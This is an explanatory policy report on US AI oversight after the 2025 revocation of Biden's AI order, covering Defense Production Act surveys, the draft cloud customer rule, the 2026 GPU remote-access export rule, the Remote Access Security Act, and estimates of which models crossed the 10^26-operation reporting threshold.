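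### The lapse of 2025 and the renewals

The argument depends on the DPA being in force, and for some weeks in 2025 it was not. Congress gave the Act an expiry clause in 1950 and has renewed the Act at least 53 times, by the count of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Section 705 is not among the Act's four permanent sections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

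The Defense Production Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November, until 30 January 2026, and in December extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). During the gap, agencies could not issue new contracts that took priority over a supplier's other work, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone.

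The effect on surveys is less clear. Section 705 says that the president keeps the section's powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the expiry clause also covers section 705, and it is hard to see how an expired section can keep its own powers in force. The two-year extension must have had some purpose, perhaps to let officials finish inquiries already begun. Still, a company served with a new survey in October 2025 would have had an argument for ignoring it.

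It is uncertain whether the DPA remained in force after 30 September 2026. On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extends "various expiring programs and authorities" to 11 December, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), which does not say whether the DPA is among them. The administration has acted as though the Act is in force. Trump invoked it on 22 October to support oil production, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026).

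Congress is considering a longer renewal of the Act. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend it to 30 September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also give public health more emphasis in the definition of national defense. If the bill passes, a question about biological weapons would be easier to defend in court than it was in 2024.

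### The older order behind the surveys

BIS's survey power comes from the DPA and from Obama's 2012 delegation, Executive Order 13603, and the survey regulation cites only those two as its authority. The revocation therefore left the regulation's legal basis intact. The draft quarterly rule would have added the 2023 order to that citation.

BIS has continued to survey other industries. According to Newsroom America, the Department of War announced on 16 November 2026 that the bureau would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

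Trump's revocation removed the instruction to use this power on AI developers but did not change the power itself. As long as the DPA is in force, a Commerce Secretary could have BIS survey those developers without a new statute or executive order. BIS would define the survey's scope, check that the government did not already have the data, and send out the letters.

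## What became of the rule on foreign cloud customers?

When Trump revoked the 2023 order, the cloud customer rule was still a draft and bound no cloud provider. Commerce had published it on 29 January 2024. The draft was based on two executive orders, and the revocation withdrew only Biden's. Trump had issued the other on the last full day of his first term.

### Why rented machines worried officials

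Anyone who can pay can rent a server from a cloud company for an hour and run any software on it. According to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the BIS notice that introduced the draft rule, foreign hackers had used rented US machines to steal data, spy and attack critical infrastructure, then moved quickly to other rented machines. They could also go through foreign resellers of US cloud capacity, which might not record who their customers are. An investigator with a subpoena might then learn only the reseller's name. BIS also feared that hackers would rent enough computing power to train a model that could automate their attacks.

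Renting was also a way around export controls. The US has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still pay for time on them. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the cloud company ships no goods, software or technology to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the cloud customer rule, Commerce would have learned about some of these rentals, but they would have stayed legal.

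### Trump's order and Biden's

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. He told Commerce to propose rules that would make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and let the department restrict accounts that foreign hackers use. Commerce asked for early comments that September, received 21, and had not published a draft when Biden signed the 2023 order two years later. Biden added the reports on AI training and the checks by foreign resellers, and BIS combined the requirements from both orders in a single proposal.

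| Duty or power in the draft | Source | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers verify foreign customers and keep records | Executive Order 13984 | Instruction stands |
| Commerce may bar or restrict customers or countries | Executive Order 13984 | Instruction stands |
| Providers make foreign resellers verify their customers | 2023 order, section 4.2(d) | Instruction withdrawn |
| Providers and resellers report foreign training runs | 2023 order, section 4.2(c) | Instruction withdrawn |

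The third row is less clear-cut than it looks because Trump's 2021 order already required rules for verifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", which could support some checks on a reseller's customers. Commerce could have finished the identity checks under that order alone, but it would probably have needed a new instruction for the training reports.

The Commerce Department seems to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the proposed rule. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), which reproduces the draft, still listed it as proposed in a copy made on 18 March 2025, two months after the revocation. AGORA records no final version or withdrawal.

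### What providers would have had to do

The draft applied to any US person that rented out basic computing resources or offered them in free trials. It defined "US person" as the quarterly reporting rule did, so it would have covered a foreign company's data center in Virginia.

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. The provider would first have had to establish whether a customer, and everyone who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it, was American. If so, the provider would have had nothing more to do. Otherwise it would have had to collect the same identifying details that Biden had listed for resellers' customers, and verify the customer's identity before opening an account. It would have kept the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last in use, and certified its program to Commerce every year, with a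 count of the foreign customers it had failed to verify.

Foreign resellers would have had to run the same kind of program, and the US provider would have been responsible for making sure they did. If Commerce asked for a reseller's written program, the provider would have had ten days to produce it. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

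Commerce could prohibit or restrict cloud accounts for a foreign person, or for people in a whole country, only if it had reasonable grounds to think that they were using US cloud services, or offering them to others, for malicious cyber activity. Training a large model was not a sufficient reason. A ban would have lapsed after a year unless Commerce extended it, and providers would have had at least 180 days to act on it.

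The reports on AI training were faster. Suppose that a Korean developer signed a contract on 1 March to train a very large model on machines that it rented from a reseller in Singapore, which in turn rented them from a US cloud company. The reseller would have had until 16 March to report to the US company, which would have had until 31 March to report to Commerce. Commerce would have learned:

- who the customer was and how it was paying;
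- roughly how many operations the run would use, on which chips, and when it would start and finish;
- how the customer protected its model weights, and any serious security breach in the last four years.

Commerce could then have asked further questions, with answers due in 15 days. The developer would not have had to wait for a reply before training, although Commerce could still have reviewed the deal under its separate rules on foreign technology transactions. The rule would have given Commerce quicker warning than the quarterly reporting rule guaranteed for runs by US developers.

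The penalties, which came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, were also heavier. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

BIS also meant to cover less obvious arrangements. In one of its examples, a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The investor must report the deal if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a model of the relevant kind. The example has no exception for allied countries, so an American stake in a French AI developer could have required a report.

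### Which rentals the draft would have caught

The draft would not have covered most of the reported Chinese rentals, because the provider was not American. Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes several of them in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). In one, the Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. The provider, an Indonesian operator, bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish summary of the Journal's reporting. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 chips. Neither provider would have had any duty under the draft unless it was itself renting the machines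 from a US company.

The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance also trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in other Southeast Asian data centers. Reports of the training do not name the providers, so it is hard to say whether the draft rule would have applied. US cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan, and the draft would have covered rentals from their foreign branches. It is less clear whether it would have covered rentals from their local subsidiaries. The draft's definition of a US person mentions only branches, and commenters had asked BIS to leave foreign subsidiaries out. But a subsidiary that held an account with its parent to rent out the parent's capacity would have been a foreign reseller.

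The draft rule would most clearly have applied to a Chinese company renting from an American one. In 2024 it emerged that ByteDance had rented advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle, according to *Безоблачно*, from the Russian technology site ServerNews, which was relaying other outlets. The rule would have required Oracle to verify ByteDance's identity, which it presumably already knew. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent inside the United States but prefer other countries because Washington can more easily monitor activity on its own soil. He adds that information about rentals in the United States is much more limited.

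Few rentals would have been large enough to require a training report. BIS left the technical test to later "interpretive rules". If it had kept the interim test in the 2023 order, a run would have had to use more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has an official performance rating of about 36,000, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which works out at 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A cluster would have needed more than 44,000 of them. INF Tech's chips come to about 5 percent of the required capacity, and Tencent's to about a third. At full speed, Tencent's could have completed 10^26 operations in five weeks, but the run would not have met the interim test because the cluster was too small.

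So the draft would mostly have produced identity records about customers of US clouds. These would have helped someone investigating a hacking campaign, but would have shown little about how Chinese companies got their computing power. How much of that power they rent is uncertain. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that renting could increase China's supply of advanced computing by at least 60 percent in 2026, but the figure depends on reports that Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, an older Nvidia model.

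### What the industry objected to

The comments that BIS summarized in its notice responded to the 2021 request, so they concern the identity checks, not the AI reports that Biden added later. Most commenters who discussed cost expected it to be substantial. Some wanted the rule limited to the services that hackers use most, while others wanted it as broad as possible. Several warned that the power to bar customers would drive foreign business to foreign clouds. A few thought the scheme would fail because hackers could get past an identity check.

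BIS conceded that some providers would face costs. It let each provider fit its checks to its size and risks, and offered exemptions to those with a good program for preventing abuse. The exemptions did not cover the reports on AI training.

The cost objection is serious, because a provider would have had to work out the nationality of every new customer, including people trying a free server. But nearly all of that cost came from Trump's half of the draft. Reports on training runs would have concerned a handful of very large contracts, and a provider knows a good deal about a customer that wants 44,000 chips for months. Evasion would also have been a problem mainly for Trump's half, because a hacker with a stolen identity can open a small account much more easily than get a billion-dollar contract. Tan points out, though, that a foreign developer could hide behind shell companies or split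 its training among several data centers.

### The export rule of November 2026

Commerce then dealt with Chinese rentals through export controls. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. At the same time it warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning did not ban the rentals, and a year later Tan described them as perfectly legal.

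That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review puts the limit at about 758 H100 chips or 334 B200s. INF Tech's reported rental is nearly seven times the limit. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to keep such customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

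The identity checks have returned in a different form. An exporter must now find out how a foreign data center screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center's operator will not disclose this, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.

BIS also maintains that many of the earlier rentals were already illegal. Since 2023 it has required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS now reads those words to cover a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. BIS has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Its new reading is hard to reconcile with its older advice that selling computing capacity is not an export. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.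 The agency's authority is clearer when it restricts a shipment of chips than when it requires a data center that already has them to get a license for its service.

The new rule applies to foreign data centers, whoever owns them, but its text does not cover computing rented from a facility inside the United States, where the 2024 draft rule on cloud customers would have been strongest. Tan had warned six months earlier that closing off only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to consider renting directly from US ones.

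### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question of authority and close the domestic gap. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote use of a controlled item, as it does for exports, and punish violations. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it would cover a foreign person who uses the item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This would include items in American data centers. But the bill would only give BIS the power to act, and nothing would change for a renter in China until the agency wrote a rule.

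The Senate version, S. 3519, comes from two Republicans and two Democrats. It covers only users connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only the rental of basic infrastructure. IAPS thinks this is too narrow, because a Chinese company could train the same model on a managed service, where the cloud provider runs more of the software. The House text seems to go much further, and might let BIS control foreigners' access to American AI models over the internet.

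Opponents have a better argument than cost, which is that a Chinese developer may be easier to watch if it rents from American cloud providers than if it uses Chinese chips at home. Tan notes that US intelligence agencies can legally collect information from these providers about foreigners abroad. If the argument is right, identifying these customers, which was roughly the approach of the 2024 draft, might be wiser than turning them away. Supporters answer that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip and allow its use by the hour. Which side is right depends largely on how much the agencies learn, and that is secret.

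By 17 November 2026 the Remote Access Security Act had still not passed the Senate, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The three it lists do not include this Act, though it could still be elsewhere in the package. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. If the current version has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

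## Which models and computing clusters crossed the reporting thresholds?

As far as outsiders can tell, no general-purpose model on the market on 20 January 2025 had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. But OpenAI had very probably finished a run of that size four months earlier, for GPT-4.5, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had just finished one for Grok 3. The companies released both models in February 2025, after the revocation. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, announced a protein model called ESM3 in June 2024 that took about ten times as many operations to train as the lower threshold for biological models.

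The order covered unfinished and planned training runs as well as large computing clusters, so the claim that no model ever triggered it is true only of the chatbots then on sale.

### How BIS proposed to count

Biden set interim thresholds in the 2023 order. BIS proposed to keep the main number and change some of the details.

| | 2023 order | BIS draft, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
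| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Links between machines | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Location | A single data center | No condition |
| One multiplication plus one addition | Not specified | Two operations |

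Training a neural network consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. The executive order did not specify whether each multiply-and-add step counted as one operation or two. In its Federal Register notice, BIS counted it as two, which it described as the industry convention. A developer that had counted each step once and arrived at 6 × 10^25 operations would have had to double the figure to 1.2 × 10^26, which was above the reporting threshold of 10^26.

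The words "without sparsity" prevented another confusion. Chip makers often quote a speed that assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero. Skipping them doubles the speed on paper but seldom helps in training a large model.

Neither text specified the precision of the arithmetic, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold varies by another factor of two. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but adequate for parts of some training runs. A cluster at the threshold therefore has about 100,000 H100s counting 16-bit operations, or 50,000 counting 8-bit operations. Most developers trained in 16 bits at the time, so 100,000 is the more natural figure.

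At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. At 40 percent of that speed, a common assumption for real clusters, the run takes 29 days and uses about 69 million hours of H100 time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, takes $2 per H100 per hour as the industry's usual price, which puts the cost of the run at about $140 million.

A company could have trained a reportable model without a reportable cluster, since 20,000 H100s could have performed 10^26 operations in just under five months.

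BIS's draft rule narrowed the order's definition of a cluster in one way and widened it in another. It required faster links, which would have excluded some older installations with links of 200 gigabits a second. It also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center. Two groups of 60,000 H100s in different data centers would each have fallen below the order's threshold, but the draft would have counted them as one cluster of 120,000 if the links between them were fast enough.

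By 2024, developers could train a single model across several computing clusters. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the computing power for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster" and that his team had to train across several. His remarks appear in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website.

### Estimating what companies do not publish

Hardly any leading developer publishes the training compute of its models, so the public depends on estimates. When Epoch AI knows a model's size and the amount of training data, it calculates the compute from those, as it did for Meta's Llama 3.1. If it knows how many chips a company used and for how long, it can multiply the two, as it did for GPT-4. Otherwise it estimates compute by comparing the model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute is known.

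Working backwards is by far the least reliable method. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times too high. An estimate of 6 × 10^25 made this way therefore can't establish whether a model is above or below 10^26.

The figures below are Epoch AI's, except the range for GPT-4.5, which is calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips and days of training, assuming 40 percent chip utilization.

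| Model | Release | Estimated operations | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision, from chips and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision, from test scores and hardware |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision, from xAI's and Musk's statements |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low precision, range 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
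| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, or 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 | Low precision from test scores; the range is from chips and duration |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No figure, but probably over 10^25 | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative, range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Uncertain, from vague company statements |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure, but probably less than GPT-4.5 | Uncertain |

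The two figures for GPT-4.5 conflict, and the higher is more credible. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. It estimated chips and days because it had better evidence about them than about the number of operations. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the low estimates give 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the high estimates give 5.7 × 10^26. The run would have stayed under the threshold only if both low estimates were right and the chips ran at less than a third of their maximum speed.

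OpenAI's hints fit the higher figure. Tootoonchian spoke of aiming for "another 10x jump", and ten times GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10^26. The newsletter *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* also guessed at a tenfold increase, based on OpenAI's remark that each new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities.

OpenAI also wrote in the technical paper released with the model that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", and deleted the line within hours, according to Fortune (2025). The statement had no bearing on the thresholds, because a model can take 10^26 operations to train and still fall short of its developer's expectations.

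The evidence that Grok 3 crossed the threshold before the revocation is stronger still. Musk said it used ten times the compute of Grok 2, which would be 3 × 10^26 operations if Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is right. That is lower than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 but three times the threshold. In early January 2025, Musk announced that xAI had finished pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Even without his announcement, the release date is nearly conclusive. xAI released Grok 3 four weeks after the revocation, and in four weeks 200,000 H100s at 40 percent use could have done less than half of the computation Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3.

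Anthropic, unusually, disclosed that one of its models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell below the threshold. After Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote about the model as an example of the new, larger scale, the company told him that it was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That is consistent with a cost of about $140 million to reach the threshold. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* took the correction as confirmation that Anthropic's next models would be scaled up roughly tenfold.

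### Finished, running and planned on 20 January 2025

Among general models on the market that day, Gemini 1.0 Ultra has the highest compute figure from Epoch AI, at half the threshold. Epoch AI has no figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. But its study of OpenAI's spending assumed that the extra training for o1 and similar models took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute of their base model, GPT-4o, so o1 would have used at most 6.5 × 10^25 operations. The most likely exception is Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video generator. Epoch AI estimated its compute at between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and only the very top of that range reaches the threshold.

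BIS was right to say in September 2024 that virtually no model in use exceeded the threshold. But OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5, which was not yet in use, that same month.

The government may well have known about the run. It probably began in May 2024, about four months after the January 2024 survey. Assembling tens of thousands of chips takes planning, so OpenAI must have been preparing for the run when the survey went out. If OpenAI received the survey, it would have had to report the planned run. Commerce later said that companies had told it of plans to train powerful models, which is consistent with this, but it did not name the companies.

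Planned training runs are the hardest to identify from outside. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 four months after the revocation, so it had surely planned that run by January 2025 and may have started it. The estimated range for the run's computing includes the reporting threshold, so it is unclear whether the run had to be reported. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Its launch presentation showed about the same amount of pre-training as for Grok 3 but more reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model practices tasks and learns from a score. If xAI reused Grok 3's base model, it had already done a large part of Grok 4's computing before Trump took office.

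The order did not make clear whether its reporting threshold included unfinished or planned training runs. In the text the White House issued, section 4.2(a) covers "ongoing or planned activities", but the interim threshold in section 4.2(b) applies to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, that threshold excluded unfinished runs. That reading would have made the words about plans nearly pointless, so Commerce would probably have won a dispute over it. BIS removed the doubt in its draft by applying the threshold to runs that a company conducts or plans to conduct within six months.

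### Which clusters qualified

Meta is the clearest example of a company that may have had to report its computing cluster but not its largest model. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2024 that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, which puts the cluster's capacity at or just over 10^20 operations a second. The largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, was still in training in 2025, and Epoch AI provisionally estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

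xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. The chip's exact speed on 16-bit numbers is 0.989 × 10^15 operations a second, so the original cluster was about one percent short of the threshold. By the launch of Grok 3, xAI said it had doubled the number of chips. Since the order also covered anyone who was developing such a cluster, xAI would have been covered before the revocation.

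It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had a cluster above the threshold. In its account of who uses the world's AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power was equivalent to 103,000 H100s in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. That was enough for roughly one threshold-sized cluster in 2023 and nearly four in 2024, but the totals include machines in many places, including those that answered users' questions. The chips that trained GPT-4.5 had a combined capacity of between 0.4 and 1.0 × 10^20 operations a second, and OpenAI had spread them over several clusters. Because the order's cluster threshold applied to single data centers, OpenAI may have done a reportable training run on machines that nobody had to report.

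OpenAI rented nearly all of its computing power in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the reporting duty in Biden's order fell on whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster. Microsoft, which owned the data centers, was the more obvious company to ask for a report. BIS never publicly settled whether a long lease counts as acquiring a cluster.

Clusters have grown quickly since then. OpenAI's partners have been building a site in Abilene, Texas, with a planned 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which would put it at nine or ten times the threshold.

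### Biological models

Far smaller organizations could reach the threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. A hundred H100s at 40 percent utilization would reach it in 29 days for about $140,000, which a well-funded university laboratory can afford.

ESM3, a protein model, easily passed the threshold of 10^23 operations. EvolutionaryScale, which former Meta researchers founded, said it used more than 10^24 operations to train the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The model learned from billions of protein sequences and from data on the proteins' shapes and functions. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, took about 2 × 10^24 operations, or twenty times the threshold. Arc released Evo 2 in February 2025, but most of the training very probably took place before the revocation, because Arc's scientists first had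 to test the model and write up the results.

At least one released model, ESM3, crossed a threshold, contrary to the claim that none did. It is much less clear that anyone had to report it. BIS had left such models for a separate survey, and EvolutionaryScale could also have argued that a protein model is not "applicable across a wide range of contexts", as Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model required. But Biden would hardly have set a threshold for biological models if he had meant to exclude them all.

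A reporting threshold of 10^23 operations would have been unworkable for general models. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted at least 324 models that were probably above it.

### Was compute the right trigger?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use training compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, then use tests of those models to decide what a developer must do. They did not claim that compute measures danger, but it tends to rise with a model's capabilities. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can in principle check the estimate against the chips and time used. Because compute also tracks cost, a high threshold spares small firms.

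Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was much more skeptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, since smaller models regularly outperform larger ones. She also noted that no deployed model met the 2023 order's threshold. She saw the policy as a bet that new dangers would appear at a scale nobody had yet reached, and thought it ignored the models already in use.

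In October 2024, Omaar raised a version of this objection in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Omaar warned BIS that compute thresholds could miss strong models and burden open-source projects. The first warning has held up much better than the second, which is weak because BIS would have counted operations run by run. A volunteer who adapted an open model such as Llama 3.1 would not have had to report unless they did 10^26 operations of their own.

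The methods that let strong models fall below the threshold had arrived with o1, a month before Omaar's comment. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. The new kind of reinforcement learning made the same amount of later training far more effective, so a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and still get an equally good model. In Epoch's illustration, a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to finish could be matched with $20 million and $2 million. For a model of GPT-4.5's likely size, a similar saving would reduce total training compute from somewhat above 10^26 operations to well below it.

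This is roughly what OpenAI did. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 and did better at coding and search, among other things. In this comparison, the compute threshold was an even worse guide to the dangers Biden had in mind. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as medium risk for help with biological weapons, but six months later it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as high risk, as a precaution.

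GPT-5 was not an outlier. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than about 6 × 10^25 operations, or three times GPT-4's compute. Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

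DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 the day Trump revoked the order. Training R1's base model had taken about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, and R1's scores in mathematics and coding were close to o1's. The reporting duty did not apply to DeepSeek because it was a foreign developer, but an American company could have trained the same model in the same way without having to report it.

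Some of the computing that makes a model capable happens outside its training run. A developer can have a large model write practice material for a small one, or train the small one to imitate the large one's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI asks whether the compute behind the large model should then count toward the small one, a question neither Biden nor BIS had answered. Reasoning models also do better when they use more computing on each question after release, but that computing counted toward neither threshold. Experiments did not count either, unless a single one exceeded a threshold. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and the final run for GPT-4.5 probably cost less than a tenth of that.

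Reinforcement learning may be only a temporary gap in the thresholds' coverage. If developers keep multiplying the compute they spend on it by ten every few months, the amount will soon be large, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5 for this reason. The draft BIS rule defined training broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, but it did not make clear whether pre-training and reinforcement learning were one run or two. A developer that spent 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have crossed the order's threshold, which counted all the compute used to train a model, but might have stayed under the draft's, which applied to each run.

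The evidence since 2024 suggests Hooker was right that a threshold of 10^26 operations would pick out the wrong models. Heim and Koessler's case for a compute threshold still holds in a weaker form, because nobody has proposed another measure that a developer knows before training begins, and early warning was a large part of what Biden wanted. Missing GPT-5 would also have been a more serious mistake than flagging GPT-4.5 unnecessarily, because it would have left BIS without test results on the more dangerous model, while the unnecessary report would have taken OpenAI a few weeks of staff time.

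That points toward a lower threshold. At 10^25 operations, Epoch AI had found 33 models worldwide by mid-2025, including every model in the table above except Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came later. It could not rule out another 22. Several of the 33 came from Chinese, European or Saudi developers whom BIS could not have surveyed. Even at that threshold, few American companies would have been included.

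BIS was inclined to raise the threshold as more companies reached it. The pressure to do so would have grown, since Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. But in July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. Companies may have trained larger models without publishing enough information for anyone to tell.

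## What did the revocation end, and what survived it?

When Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, he withdrew Biden's instructions to federal agencies but did not cancel what the agencies had already done to carry them out. The AI Safety Institute, its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a set of conditions on buying synthetic DNA with federal research money all outlasted the order. The DNA conditions were then uncertain for eighteen months because of a different order, which Trump signed in May 2025.

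### Two orders in one week

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes the 2023 order in one line, as item 59 in a list of 78 of Biden's actions. Trump's opening statement of purpose covers diversity programs, immigration, climate policy and inflation, but not AI. His only immediate instruction to agency heads was to stop carrying out "DEI ideology".

Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House offices, to review everything the government had done under the 78 revoked items and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. He also gave them 45 days, until 6 March, to send him a list of further Biden-era orders to rescind. The national security adviser had the same deadline to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

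Three days after the revocation, Trump gave his reasons for it in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order sets a policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It directed three advisers (on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security) to identify actions taken under the 2023 order that "are or may be" inconsistent with that policy or obstacles to it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, and grant every available exemption in the meantime.

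The words "may be" make that test broad enough to cover almost anything. But national security is one of the policy's three aims, so an official who wanted to keep a program on biological weapons or cyberattacks had an argument for keeping it. Trump named only two documents that had to change, both White House budget office memoranda on agencies' own use of AI, and he gave the office 60 days to revise them.

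The White House does not appear to have published a list of the three advisers' findings, so what happened to each program has to be inferred from later announcements.

### Why the agencies' work outlasted the order

When an agency acts on a president's instruction, the legal force of the result comes from the statute that gave the agency its power, or from a contract or grant. Revoking the instruction does not change that source. Trump's lawyers wrote both orders on this understanding. Each preserves the authority that the law gives agencies and applies only as far as existing law allows.

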